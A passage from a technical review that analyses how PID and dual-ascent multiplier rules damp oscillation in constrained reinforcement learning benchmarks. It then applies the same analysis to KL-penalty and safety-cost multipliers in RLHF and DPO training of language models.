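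The fixed multiplier is also not a reliable upper bound. The researchers chose it from smoothed curves, and on Circle it produced a cost of 4.8 against a limit of 25. On Ant, its return had a standard deviation of almost 6,700, so at least one run must have failed badly.

### What this comparison says about damping

The scores cover only the last 5% of training, or roughly the last 87 of each run's 1,750 multiplier updates. A rule that swung widely for 1,600 updates and then settled would score the same as one that was steady from the start. The average can also hide an oscillation that is still going on.

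The PID gains are a bigger limitation. The study used one setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 with no derivative term, while plain dual ascent had a step size of 0.035. With a K_P that small, a violation of 50 adds only 0.005 to λ, which is too little to damp the oscillation. In effect, the study compared two integral controllers, with the PID version 350 times slower. In the linear loop, slowing the integral by that factor raises the damping ratio about 19-fold, so a smoother PID curve would not show that the proportional term had helped.

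The slow integral probably explains PID's failure on Goal with a limit of 10. The sweep suggests a multiplier of 4.67 there, and λ started at 1. Raising λ by the other 3.67 required errors that summed to 36,700, an average violation of 21 over the entire run. Plain dual ascent needed a sum of only 105 for the same increase. PID ended 17.5 above the limit, so λ was probably still rising when training stopped.

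These gains are much smaller than the K_P of 0.25 or 1 that Stooke and colleagues used, but the values are directly comparable only if the cost has the same scale in both programs. Spoor and colleagues do not describe rescaling the episode cost before it reaches the controller, though they do use the gradient ratio of Stooke and colleagues.

The ratio of K_P to K_I avoids the problem because rescaling the cost changes both gains by the same factor. This ratio is 1 here, 10 for the PID baseline of Zhang and colleagues, and 100 in the PointGoal1 test by Stooke and colleagues. By the earlier rule of thumb, these ratios are enough for critical damping only if the cost oscillates with a period of at most about 3, 31 and 314 updates, respectively. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one PID setting and call for a broader search.

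### OmniSafe's case study

OmniSafe's *Case Study* examines oscillation directly by plotting the distribution of episode costs over all 10 million training steps on four tasks. It compares methods by their largest violations and how often their costs stay below the limit. PPO-Lagrangian violated the limit frequently and had large extremes, which were markedly reduced by replacing plain dual ascent with PID.

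This comparison covers the whole run, as a test of damping should, but the page gives no figures for the reduction. The comparison also excludes points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which removes some of the extremes it is meant to compare. An oscillating method has a larger standard deviation, so its cutoff is also farther from the mean than a steady method's.

OmniSafe's benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, gives numbers only for the end of training. All tasks have a cost limit of 25, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation.

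| Task | Plain: return | Plain: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 13.3 | 21.7 ± 32.1 | 10.6 | 30.7 ± 7.5 |
| PointGoal1 | 13.0 | 25.8 ± 35.0 | 8.4 | 25.7 ± 7.8 |
| PointButton1 | 4.6 | 20.8 ± 35.8 | 1.2 | 29.4 ± 12.1 |
| Hopper | 962 | 14.0 ± 19.3 | 1,713 | 9.0 ± 4.3 |
| Walker | 2,982 | 13.5 ± 14.6 | 2,183 | 14.1 ± 10.3 |

On all eight navigation tasks in the benchmark, PID had a smaller spread in cost and a lower return than plain dual ascent. Its mean cost was below the limit of 25 on two of these tasks, compared with three for plain dual ascent. The smaller spread is weak evidence of damping, because differences between episodes and between seeds also affect the spread, and an agent that moves less tends to have more uniform costs.

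PID control doesn't always reduce return. In OmniSafe's tests of the same two rules with TRPO, PID had a slightly higher return on PointGoal1 (19.2 vs. 18.5) and a slightly lower cost (21.4 vs. 23.0). But it had the lower return on six of the eight navigation tasks.

### Recovery times in CSPO

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, propose a rival rule and use PID as one of their baselines. Their method keeps plain dual ascent but adds a second penalty while the cost is above the limit. The policy then trains with an effective multiplier of

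λ + s × violation / ‖∇J_C‖²

where s is a strength between 0 and 1. This is a proportional term that acts only during violations. Dividing by the squared length of the cost gradient weakens the correction where a small change in the policy changes the cost a lot. It also means that counting each collision as 10 instead of 1 doesn't change the push that the term gives the policy. Moreover, the program re-estimates the violation during PPO's policy steps, so the penalty fades as the estimated cost falls.

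The study measures recovery time, the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit. Each epoch is one multiplier update. The study also counts violations after the first 30% of training. The table shows five of its nine tasks, all with a limit of 25 and five seeds. Each cell lists plain dual ascent first and PID second.

| Task | Recovery time | Violations | Final return |
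|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 26.3, 9.3 | 110, 118 | 1,841, 2,798 |
| Ant | 14.0, 8.9 | 122, 135 | 3,134, 3,190 |
| Hopper | 20.7, 9.5 | 83, 114 | 607, 1,579 |
| CarButton | 11.8, 12.3 | 214, 108 | 0.5, −1.4 |
| PointGoal | 7.1, 6.5 | 112, 144 | 21.8, 6.4 |

PID recovered faster on seven of the nine tasks but had more violations on seven. Both can be true if the violation count is the number of epochs in violation. It almost certainly is, because 110 separate violations of 26 epochs each would not fit into a 500-epoch run. Dividing the count by the recovery time then gives a rough number of separate violations. On HalfCheetah, plain dual ascent had about four long violations and PID had about thirteen short ones.

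A well-damped loop could produce this pattern. If the true cost were exactly at the limit, noise alone would produce about 175 violations in the 350 epochs counted, and PID's counts range from 108 to 148. The study doesn't report the size of the violations, so readers can't tell harmless scatter from real violations.

CSPO recovered faster than PID on all nine tasks. CSPO also uses a form of proportional control, so this result is not strong evidence against proportional control. The researchers chose s separately for the two groups of tasks, 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the speed-limited robots. Their table of training parameters lists no PID gains, so readers can't judge whether PID was tuned comparably.

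### One task in three studies

All three studies used OmniSafe's code to train a point robot to reach goals, with a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives the return, then the cost.

| Study | Training steps | Plain dual ascent | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoor and colleagues | 35 million | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| OmniSafe | 10 million | 13.0, 25.8 | 8.4, 25.7 |
| Belouadah and colleagues | 10 million | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 |

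PID's return varies almost fourfold across the three studies, and both its return and its cost are highest in the study with the very slow integral. In the other two, PID kept the cost near the limit, but the agent learned little about reaching goals. An overly strong early penalty could cause this, as in the experiment where Stooke and colleagues raised K_I to 0.1, but the final scores are not enough to confirm it.

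Even the two results for plain dual ascent after 10 million steps differ by nearly 9, more than many of the differences between rules. Belouadah and colleagues score agents by averaging the last 100 epochs after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the data, while OmniSafe evaluates agents at the end of training.

The choice of limit magnifies small differences on this task. In the study by Spoor and colleagues, each extra unit of permitted cost added about one unit of return, so a rule whose cost settles five units below its limit could lose about five units of return. A benchmark with only one limit can therefore favor a rule because of where its cost happens to settle.

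### Several constraints at once

When a task has several constraints, each has its own multiplier, but all the multipliers act on the same policy. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, tested PID on a task where a ball-shaped robot circles an arena. The robot must stay inside a boundary and move neither too fast nor too slowly. They tried 30 combinations of gains with five seeds each, using a version of PPO that also reduces conflicts between the constraints' gradients. Only a narrow range of gains, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs relatively steady near their limits.

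Coupling can narrow the range of usable gains in two ways. If several constraints push the policy in the same direction, their effects add up. In the linear loop, three identical active constraints are equivalent to tripling c². With the settings of the worked run, the gain needed for critical damping falls from 19 to about 11, but the gain at which the loop diverges falls from about 2,000 to about 670. If the constraints conflict, their penalties can partly cancel. For example, an agent that alternates between sprinting and stopping can break both speed limits, and raising both multipliers may do little to correct it.

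Some of the other settings in the sweep may still work, though, because each plotted curve averages all the runs with the same value of one gain. The curve for K_I = 0.01, for instance, averages 30 runs across two values of K_P and three of K_D, so a few unstable combinations could hide a good one. The sweep also has no runs with K_P = 0, so it doesn't show whether plain dual ascent would have been more or less sensitive. The formula printed in the paper would accumulate the integral twice, but the experiments used code released by other researchers.

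Lim and Yoo also propose a rival method, which computes a constrained policy step directly instead of learning multipliers. Their main comparisons used PID baselines with a K_I of 0.002 or 0.005, two to five times the value that looked most stable in their own sweep. They kept these settings from the earlier code. The PPO versions failed to follow the circle reliably even with two constraints, so Lim and Yoo dropped them from the later tests. These results are a fair reason to be wary of copying gains from one task to another, but they do not measure how well a tuned PID rule could perform.

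### What a fair test would report

A fair test would give every rule the same tuning budget and use different seeds for tuning and for the final comparison. Plain dual ascent needs a search over α, just as PID needs one over its gains. The report should list those gains along with the cost's scale, any smoothing, and any rescaling of the policy gradient. Testing K_P = 0 at every value of K_I would separate the effect of damping from the effect of a faster or slower integral.

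The cost limits should include some where a small change in the limit greatly affects the return and some where it has little effect. Spoor and colleagues recommend limits for all eight of their tasks, based on how steeply the return rises with the permitted cost. They suggest 15 and 40 for Goal and 20 and 150 for Circle. They suggest three for Hopper (5, 200 and 400), because its curve is steep below a cost of about 25, nearly flat up to about 300, and then steep again.

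A comparison should count violations throughout training, without removing outliers, and report their rate and mean size as well as the cumulative violation. It should also show the cost curves of individual runs. Some of this may not require new training, since Spoor and colleagues offer the curves for individual seeds on request.

Five seeds are too few to detect differences of the usual size. If violation rates vary as much as Zhang and colleagues reported for PPO on RacecarGoal (a spread of 22 to 25 percentage points), a standard test needs about 14 seeds per rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference, and nearly 90 for a 10-point difference. Comparing two rules at two limits on eight tasks, with 14 seeds each, would take 448 runs. At the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues report, that is about 10,300 core-hours, less than a fifth of what their study used.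 Trying ten settings per rule on three other seeds, at one limit per task, would add about 11,000 core-hours.

Finally, the test should compare returns at equal violation, because any rule can reduce violations by aiming for a lower cost. One way is to train agents with each rule at several internal limits, some stricter than the real one, and plot the return against the cumulative violation of the real limit. If PID's curve lies above plain dual ascent's, PID achieves a higher return for the same total violation. The scatter plots by Stooke and colleagues come closest to this, but they vary the gains instead of the internal limit.

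## Controlling KL divergence and safety costs in language-model training

Language-model training contains similar feedback loops. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats the language model as a policy and each word it produces as an action. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model only approximates human judgment, so optimizing this score too far can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Most trainers therefore penalize movement away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Some also set a limit on harmful content, with its own multiplier.

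### A KL penalty and a KL target

Trainers measure how far the trained model π has moved from the reference model ρ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over responses y that the trained model generates. Suppose the reference model gives two possible next words a 50% chance each, and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%. The KL divergence for that word is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. Over 24 such words, it adds up to about 4.6.

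Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score r:

training reward = r − β log(π(y)/ρ(y))

The KL penalty keeps the model in the range where the reward model is reliable, and it also acts as an entropy bonus. With a fixed β, the user chooses how heavily to penalize moving away from the reference model but doesn't know what the final KL will be. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values.

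The KL also depends on the scale of the reward. If the scores of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best policy for a given β has a KL of s²/(2β²), so halving β or doubling the reward scale quadruples the KL.

With a KL target, the user sets the KL they want and the program adjusts β to match it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, point out that β behaves like a Lagrange multiplier, with the KL as the cost and the target as the limit. But the usual update rules multiply β by a positive factor, so it never reaches zero, and they lower it whenever the KL is well below the target. They therefore move the KL towards the target from either side, whereas a cost limit only keeps it from going above.

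### Two early rules for β

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, including a version with an adaptive KL penalty coefficient, β. After each policy update, the algorithm measures the KL divergence between the old and new policies. It doubles β if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves β if it is below the target divided by 1.5.

This KL doesn't accumulate over training, because each update starts from the latest policy. A new β takes effect within one update, so large changes in β do little harm. The rule can still make β oscillate. It leaves β unchanged when the KL is within a band whose upper limit is 2.25 times its lower limit. If the KL is inversely proportional to the square of β, doubling β divides the KL by four, which can move it across the whole band, from twice the target to half the target. Halving β then returns the KL to twice the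 target, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. In the original experiments, the KL rarely missed its target by much and β adjusted quickly, but the penalty performed worse than PPO's usual clipping.

Ziegler and colleagues instead controlled the KL from the fixed reference model, which does build up over many updates. Their rule is much gentler:

e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

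new β = β × (1 + Ke)

They used K = 0.1, so β changes by at most 2% per update. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) adopted the same rule, generally with K = 0.2. The table shows what happens if β starts at 0.1 and the KL stays at twice the target for ten updates.

| Rule | β after 1 update | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling and halving | 0.200 | 3.2 | 102 |
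| Ziegler, K = 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.122 |
| Ziegler, K = 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| Ziegler, K = 0.1, without clipping | 0.110 | 0.161 | 0.259 |

At K = 0.1, doubling β takes 35 updates, which is still a small part of a run. The style experiments used two million responses in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates.

### Why the "proportional" controller integrates

Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a log-space proportional controller. The change in β is proportional to the error, but β itself is the product of all past changes. Taking logarithms gives, for small steps,

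new ln β ≈ ln β + Ke

This is integral control of ln β, so it has the same lag as plain dual ascent. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the KL is zero. If the KL stays below 80% of the target for the first 50 updates, β shrinks to 36% of its starting value. The penalty is then at its weakest just as the KL gets close to the target. Returning β to its starting value takes another 51 updates with the KL at least 20% above the target.

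A simple model shows how strongly this loop can swing. Suppose the KL would settle in proportion to 1/β², as in the normal-distribution case, and that the policy needs about T updates to close most of the gap to its new level. For errors within the clipping range, the damping ratio is

ζ ≈ 1/√(8KT)

With K = 0.1 and T = 50, the damping ratio ζ is 0.16 and the oscillation period is about 100 updates. Each swing is about 60% as large as the one before. Critical damping at the same K would require the policy to adjust in little more than one update.

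Clipping limits how fast ln β can accumulate error. Without it, the 50 early updates with a KL near zero would reduce β to about 0.5% of its starting value, and the later overshoot would be much larger. But clipping also makes the controller respond the same way to a KL of 1.2 times the target as to a KL of ten times the target, and it adds no damping near the target, where the error is too small to be clipped.

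### Adding a proportional term

The remedy, as for a cost multiplier, is to store the running sum in ln β and add a temporary term K_P × e when computing the penalty. In the simple model, this multiplies the damping ratio by 1 + 2K_P. With K = 0.1 and T = 50, critical damping needs a K_P of about 2.7. A KL 10% above the target would then immediately raise β by about 30%, and this increase would disappear once the KL returned to the target. Noise also limits K_P, because a 5% error in the measured KL would move β by about 14%.

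Researchers had already used a proportional-integral controller to adjust the KL weight in variational autoencoders, which compress data into a short code and learn to reconstruct the data from it. The KL term measures how far the distribution of codes is from a fixed simple distribution. If it falls to nearly zero, the codes carry no useful information, a failure that often occurs in language modeling. If it is too high, newly generated samples become less accurate.

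Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *ControlVAE*, set the weight after every training step by

β = K_P/(1 + exp(target − KL)) + K_I × (sum of all past values of KL − target) + β_min

The first term rises from 0 to K_P as the KL passes the target, so it cannot produce a sudden large penalty. The second term holds β at the value that keeps the KL on target. Shao and colleagues left out the derivative term because of noise. They report that the controller prevented the KL from vanishing in language modeling and made the generated text more diverse.

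The recommended gains are K_P = 0.01 and K_I between 0.0001 and 0.001. The proportional term has a slope of at most K_P/4, so its effective gain near the target is 0.0025, or 2.5 to 25 times K_I. By the earlier rule of thumb, that is enough for critical damping only if the oscillation period is below about 8 steps at the largest K_I or 79 steps at the smallest. Far from the target, the proportional term is nearly flat, and only the integral term responds to further changes. Using this controller for RLHF would probably require a larger K_P.

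The same reasoning applies to an entropy target, which keeps a model from becoming too certain of its choices. The KL divergence from a uniform reference over n options is ln n minus the entropy, so a minimum entropy sets a maximum for that KL. A rule that raises the entropy bonus's coefficient by a fixed percentage whenever entropy is too low also integrates the error in the coefficient's logarithm, and it can overshoot for the same reason.

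### How recent work sets β

Adaptive rules are still in use. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses PPO's doubling rule with a KL target of 0.02 and keeps β between 0.01 and 5. In the ten-update example, β would reach the upper limit at the sixth update. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes a KL version of PPO that updates β by plain dual ascent to bring the KL towards its target.

*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to generate circuits for power converters, multiplies β by exp(α(KL − target)) and keeps β within bounds. This update integrates the KL error in ln β, as the rule of Ziegler and colleagues does, although the paper calls it smooth proportional control. The bounds apply to the stored value of β, so they prevent hidden windup.

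Other researchers keep the weights fixed. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The paper subtracts two weighted costs and describes the weights as static Lagrange multipliers. That description fits the policy optimization, but the weights don't rise when a cost exceeds its limit, so the method doesn't enforce the limits.

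A third option is to change where the penalty applies. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) trains a model on arithmetic with longer numbers than it has seen before. Despite the title, it keeps the KL term but multiplies the penalty at each token by the old model's confidence raised to a power. With a power of 10, a token with 99.9% confidence keeps 99% of its penalty and one with 50% confidence keeps 0.1%, so the model can explore where it is unsure. Over nine seeds, powers from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, although the margins of error were large. Performance showed early signs of instability at 1,000 and dropped sharply at 10,000.

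### Safe RLHF's multiplier

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a learned multiplier for harmful content. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings and a cost model from the harmlessness rankings, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones. Training aimed to maximize average reward while keeping average cost below a threshold.

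The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

new ln λ = ln λ + αλ × (average cost − threshold)

This keeps λ above zero without a projection, but makes the step size depend on λ. For small steps, λ changes by about αλ² times the error, so it moves nine times as fast at λ = 3 as at λ = 1. The table starts from λ = 1 with α = 0.01, the values for the first round of training, and assumes a constant error of +1 or −1.

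| Updates | Cost too high: Safe RLHF | Cost too high: plain dual ascent | Cost below threshold: Safe RLHF | Cost below threshold: plain dual ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 0.1 |

A lasting violation therefore makes λ grow faster and faster, while a λ near zero takes a long time to grow large enough to have an effect again. In the linear loop, the ninefold step size at λ = 3 would cut the damping ratio to a third. Dai and colleagues also update λ using a moving average of the cost, which reduces damping, just as positive momentum does.

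As in the PID method of Stooke and colleagues, the program divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. This would normally weaken the KL penalty as λ rose. Dai and colleagues avoid that by adding half the penalty to the reward and half to the cost. After the division, the KL coefficient is β/2 whatever the value of λ, or 0.05 with their fixed β of 0.1.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, in three rounds. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, and α rose from 0.01 to 0.04. By human judgment, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. The multiplier does not explain all of this improvement, because between rounds the researchers also collected new preference data, retrained both scoring models and, from the second round, added prompts on which earlier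 versions had failed.

A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's comparisons. This is evidence that automatic adjustment can remove the need to search for a good fixed weight, but not that a changing weight is better than a well-chosen fixed one. The KL penalty gives each λ a single best policy, so a fixed weight close to the correct λ could in principle lead to the same model.

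Errors in the cost model also affect the multiplier. The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. If it underestimates harm, λ falls even though the true constraint isn't met. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

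*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the update to models that handle images as well as text, keeping the moving average and the split KL penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead. For settings where every intermediate model must be safe, *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with high probability, all the policies its algorithm runs are safe, including the slightly altered ones used only to collect human feedback.

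### How the KL penalty limits the multiplier's step size

If the policy adapts fully before each multiplier update, the KL penalty determines how large a step the multiplier can take. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) derives the relation. For a single constraint, raising λ by a small amount changes the average constrained score by that amount times v/β, where v is the variance of the score under the current policy. Near the solution, each update therefore multiplies the error in λ by

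1 − αv/β

The multiplier overshoots if α is above β/v and diverges if α is above 2β/v. With v = 1 and β = 0.3, these limits are 0.3 and 0.6. Lowering β to 0.1 cuts both limits to a third, so a trainer who relaxes the KL penalty may also need to lower α. This overshoot has a different cause from the one in the linear loop, because the policy has no lag here.

The experiment used learned scores on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset. The policy chose between two existing responses to each prompt, maximizing safety subject to a minimum level of helpfulness, the reverse of Safe RLHF. After 1,000 iterations, the estimated constraint violation had dropped from 0.2394 to 0.0006 on the training prompts and was zero on the test prompts. The final policy used the average λ. Each λ has one best policy, so averaging λ gives a single usable policy rather than a random mixture of earlier ones. Training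 a model to write new text is harder because PPO doesn't find the best policy between λ updates.

### Limits against reward over-optimization

Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers to stop training from pushing reward scores too high. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward (METEOR) measured how much the model's reply overlapped with a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used a separate average of text-quality and diversity measures as a stand-in for human judgment.

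As each reward increased, this evaluation score rose and then fell. The researchers call the turning point a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the turning points found for each reward separately. The researchers estimated this pair by fitting a surface to the results of earlier runs, which gave 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

Their three constrained methods use these values differently:

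| Method | Objective | Constraint on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference model | Equal to the proxy point |
| All-PPO | Maximize the rewards, within a KL limit | At most the proxy point |

Over five seeds, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had better evaluation scores than ordinary PPO, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead of μ-PPO. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. All-PPO kept both rewards below their limits but performed worse than the other two constrained methods.

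Several details of the multiplier update fit the earlier analysis. Moskovitz and colleagues set the optimizer's momentum to only 0.1, because with more momentum the multipliers stayed high for too long after the model satisfied a constraint. They updated the multipliers from the measured rewards instead of the critics' predictions, which were inaccurate early in training. Their pseudocode updates the multipliers during each of PPO's five passes over a batch, so every measured error counts about five times.

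They passed each stored multiplier through a squashing function, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for equality constraints. This can cause windup because the update is multiplied by the function's slope. For equality constraints the function is tanh, whose slope is about 0.01 at a stored value of 3, so the multiplier moves about a hundred times more slowly there than near zero. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports this problem with a reward model based on a language model. The multipliers stayed high for too long once the constraints were satisfied, and low for too long in the opposite case. The researchers replaced the function with clipping at −1 and 1.

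### Primal-dual DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model or PPO. It still has a coefficient β that controls how close the model stays to the reference model. Some variants, including *β-DPO* (2024), change β during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) chooses one of three values of β for each pair, then uses the batch average as the new baseline. The baseline accumulates past adjustments, but it is not updated using measured KL divergence.

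Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, add a cost constraint to DPO. They first train one model on helpfulness preferences. A second model then learns from harmfulness preferences, and the first model supplies the reward information in its training objective. After each round of training, the theoretical version updates

new λ = min(2ρ, max(0, λ + α × estimated cost))

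where ρ is an upper bound on λ⋆ from Slater's condition and the cost limit is zero. This is plain dual ascent with a safe cap. The convergence theorem covers a mixture of the policies from all the rounds, not the last one.

The two practical versions are simpler. One keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and adapts λ for 20 steps, using a cost model from Dai and colleagues. It updates ln λ and caps λ at 10. λ rose while the cost was above the threshold and fell once it was below.

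Its multiplier step size is 0.5, at least twelve times as large as in Safe RLHF and the same nominal value that Li and colleagues chose to make a plain multiplier unstable. The program averages the cost over the last 128 responses, or eight steps at the stated batch size of 16, which is a long delay in a 20-step run.

The results at different thresholds suggest that training had not settled. Higher scores are better in both columns.

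| Cost threshold | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

Raising the threshold from 1.495 to 1.5 improved helpfulness by 5.7 points. With λ capped at 10, an extra 0.005 of permitted cost should add at most 0.05 to the return. The scoring models may use a different scale from the training objective, but the scales would have to differ by a factor of more than 100 to explain the gap. More likely, the final scores depended on chance and on the value of λ when training stopped.

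Du and colleagues report that adapting λ gave significantly better results than fixing it at 2, but their tables make this hard to assess. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, the version with λ fixed at 3 scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness, better on both measures than the adaptive version at its chosen threshold of 1.495.

### Direct evidence of oscillation

The clearest multiplier traces come from the GPT-2 experiments. Moskovitz and colleagues plot example runs in which All-PPO's multipliers and rewards oscillate, and they think this instability probably explains the method's weaker results. All-PPO maximizes the same scores that its constraints cap, so the net weight on a score changes sign when its multiplier crosses the score's weight in the objective, much as in the two-lever example.

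ξ-PPO did better, but its METEOR multiplier also oscillated between long stable periods. When the researchers trained three seeds for three times as long, one run became unstable after about twice the usual training time, and its METEOR score fell below the constraint. As with the ReLOAD walker, averaging over runs can hide such oscillations.

There is much less evidence from larger models. Dai and colleagues plot λ and the smoothed cost for the first of Safe RLHF's three rounds. In the adaptive run by Du and colleagues, λ rises and falls only once, so the run is too short to establish a period or show whether the swings would die out. Li and colleagues deliberately provoked the instability in their plain run. None of these three experiments measures how often multipliers oscillate at the step sizes trainers normally choose.
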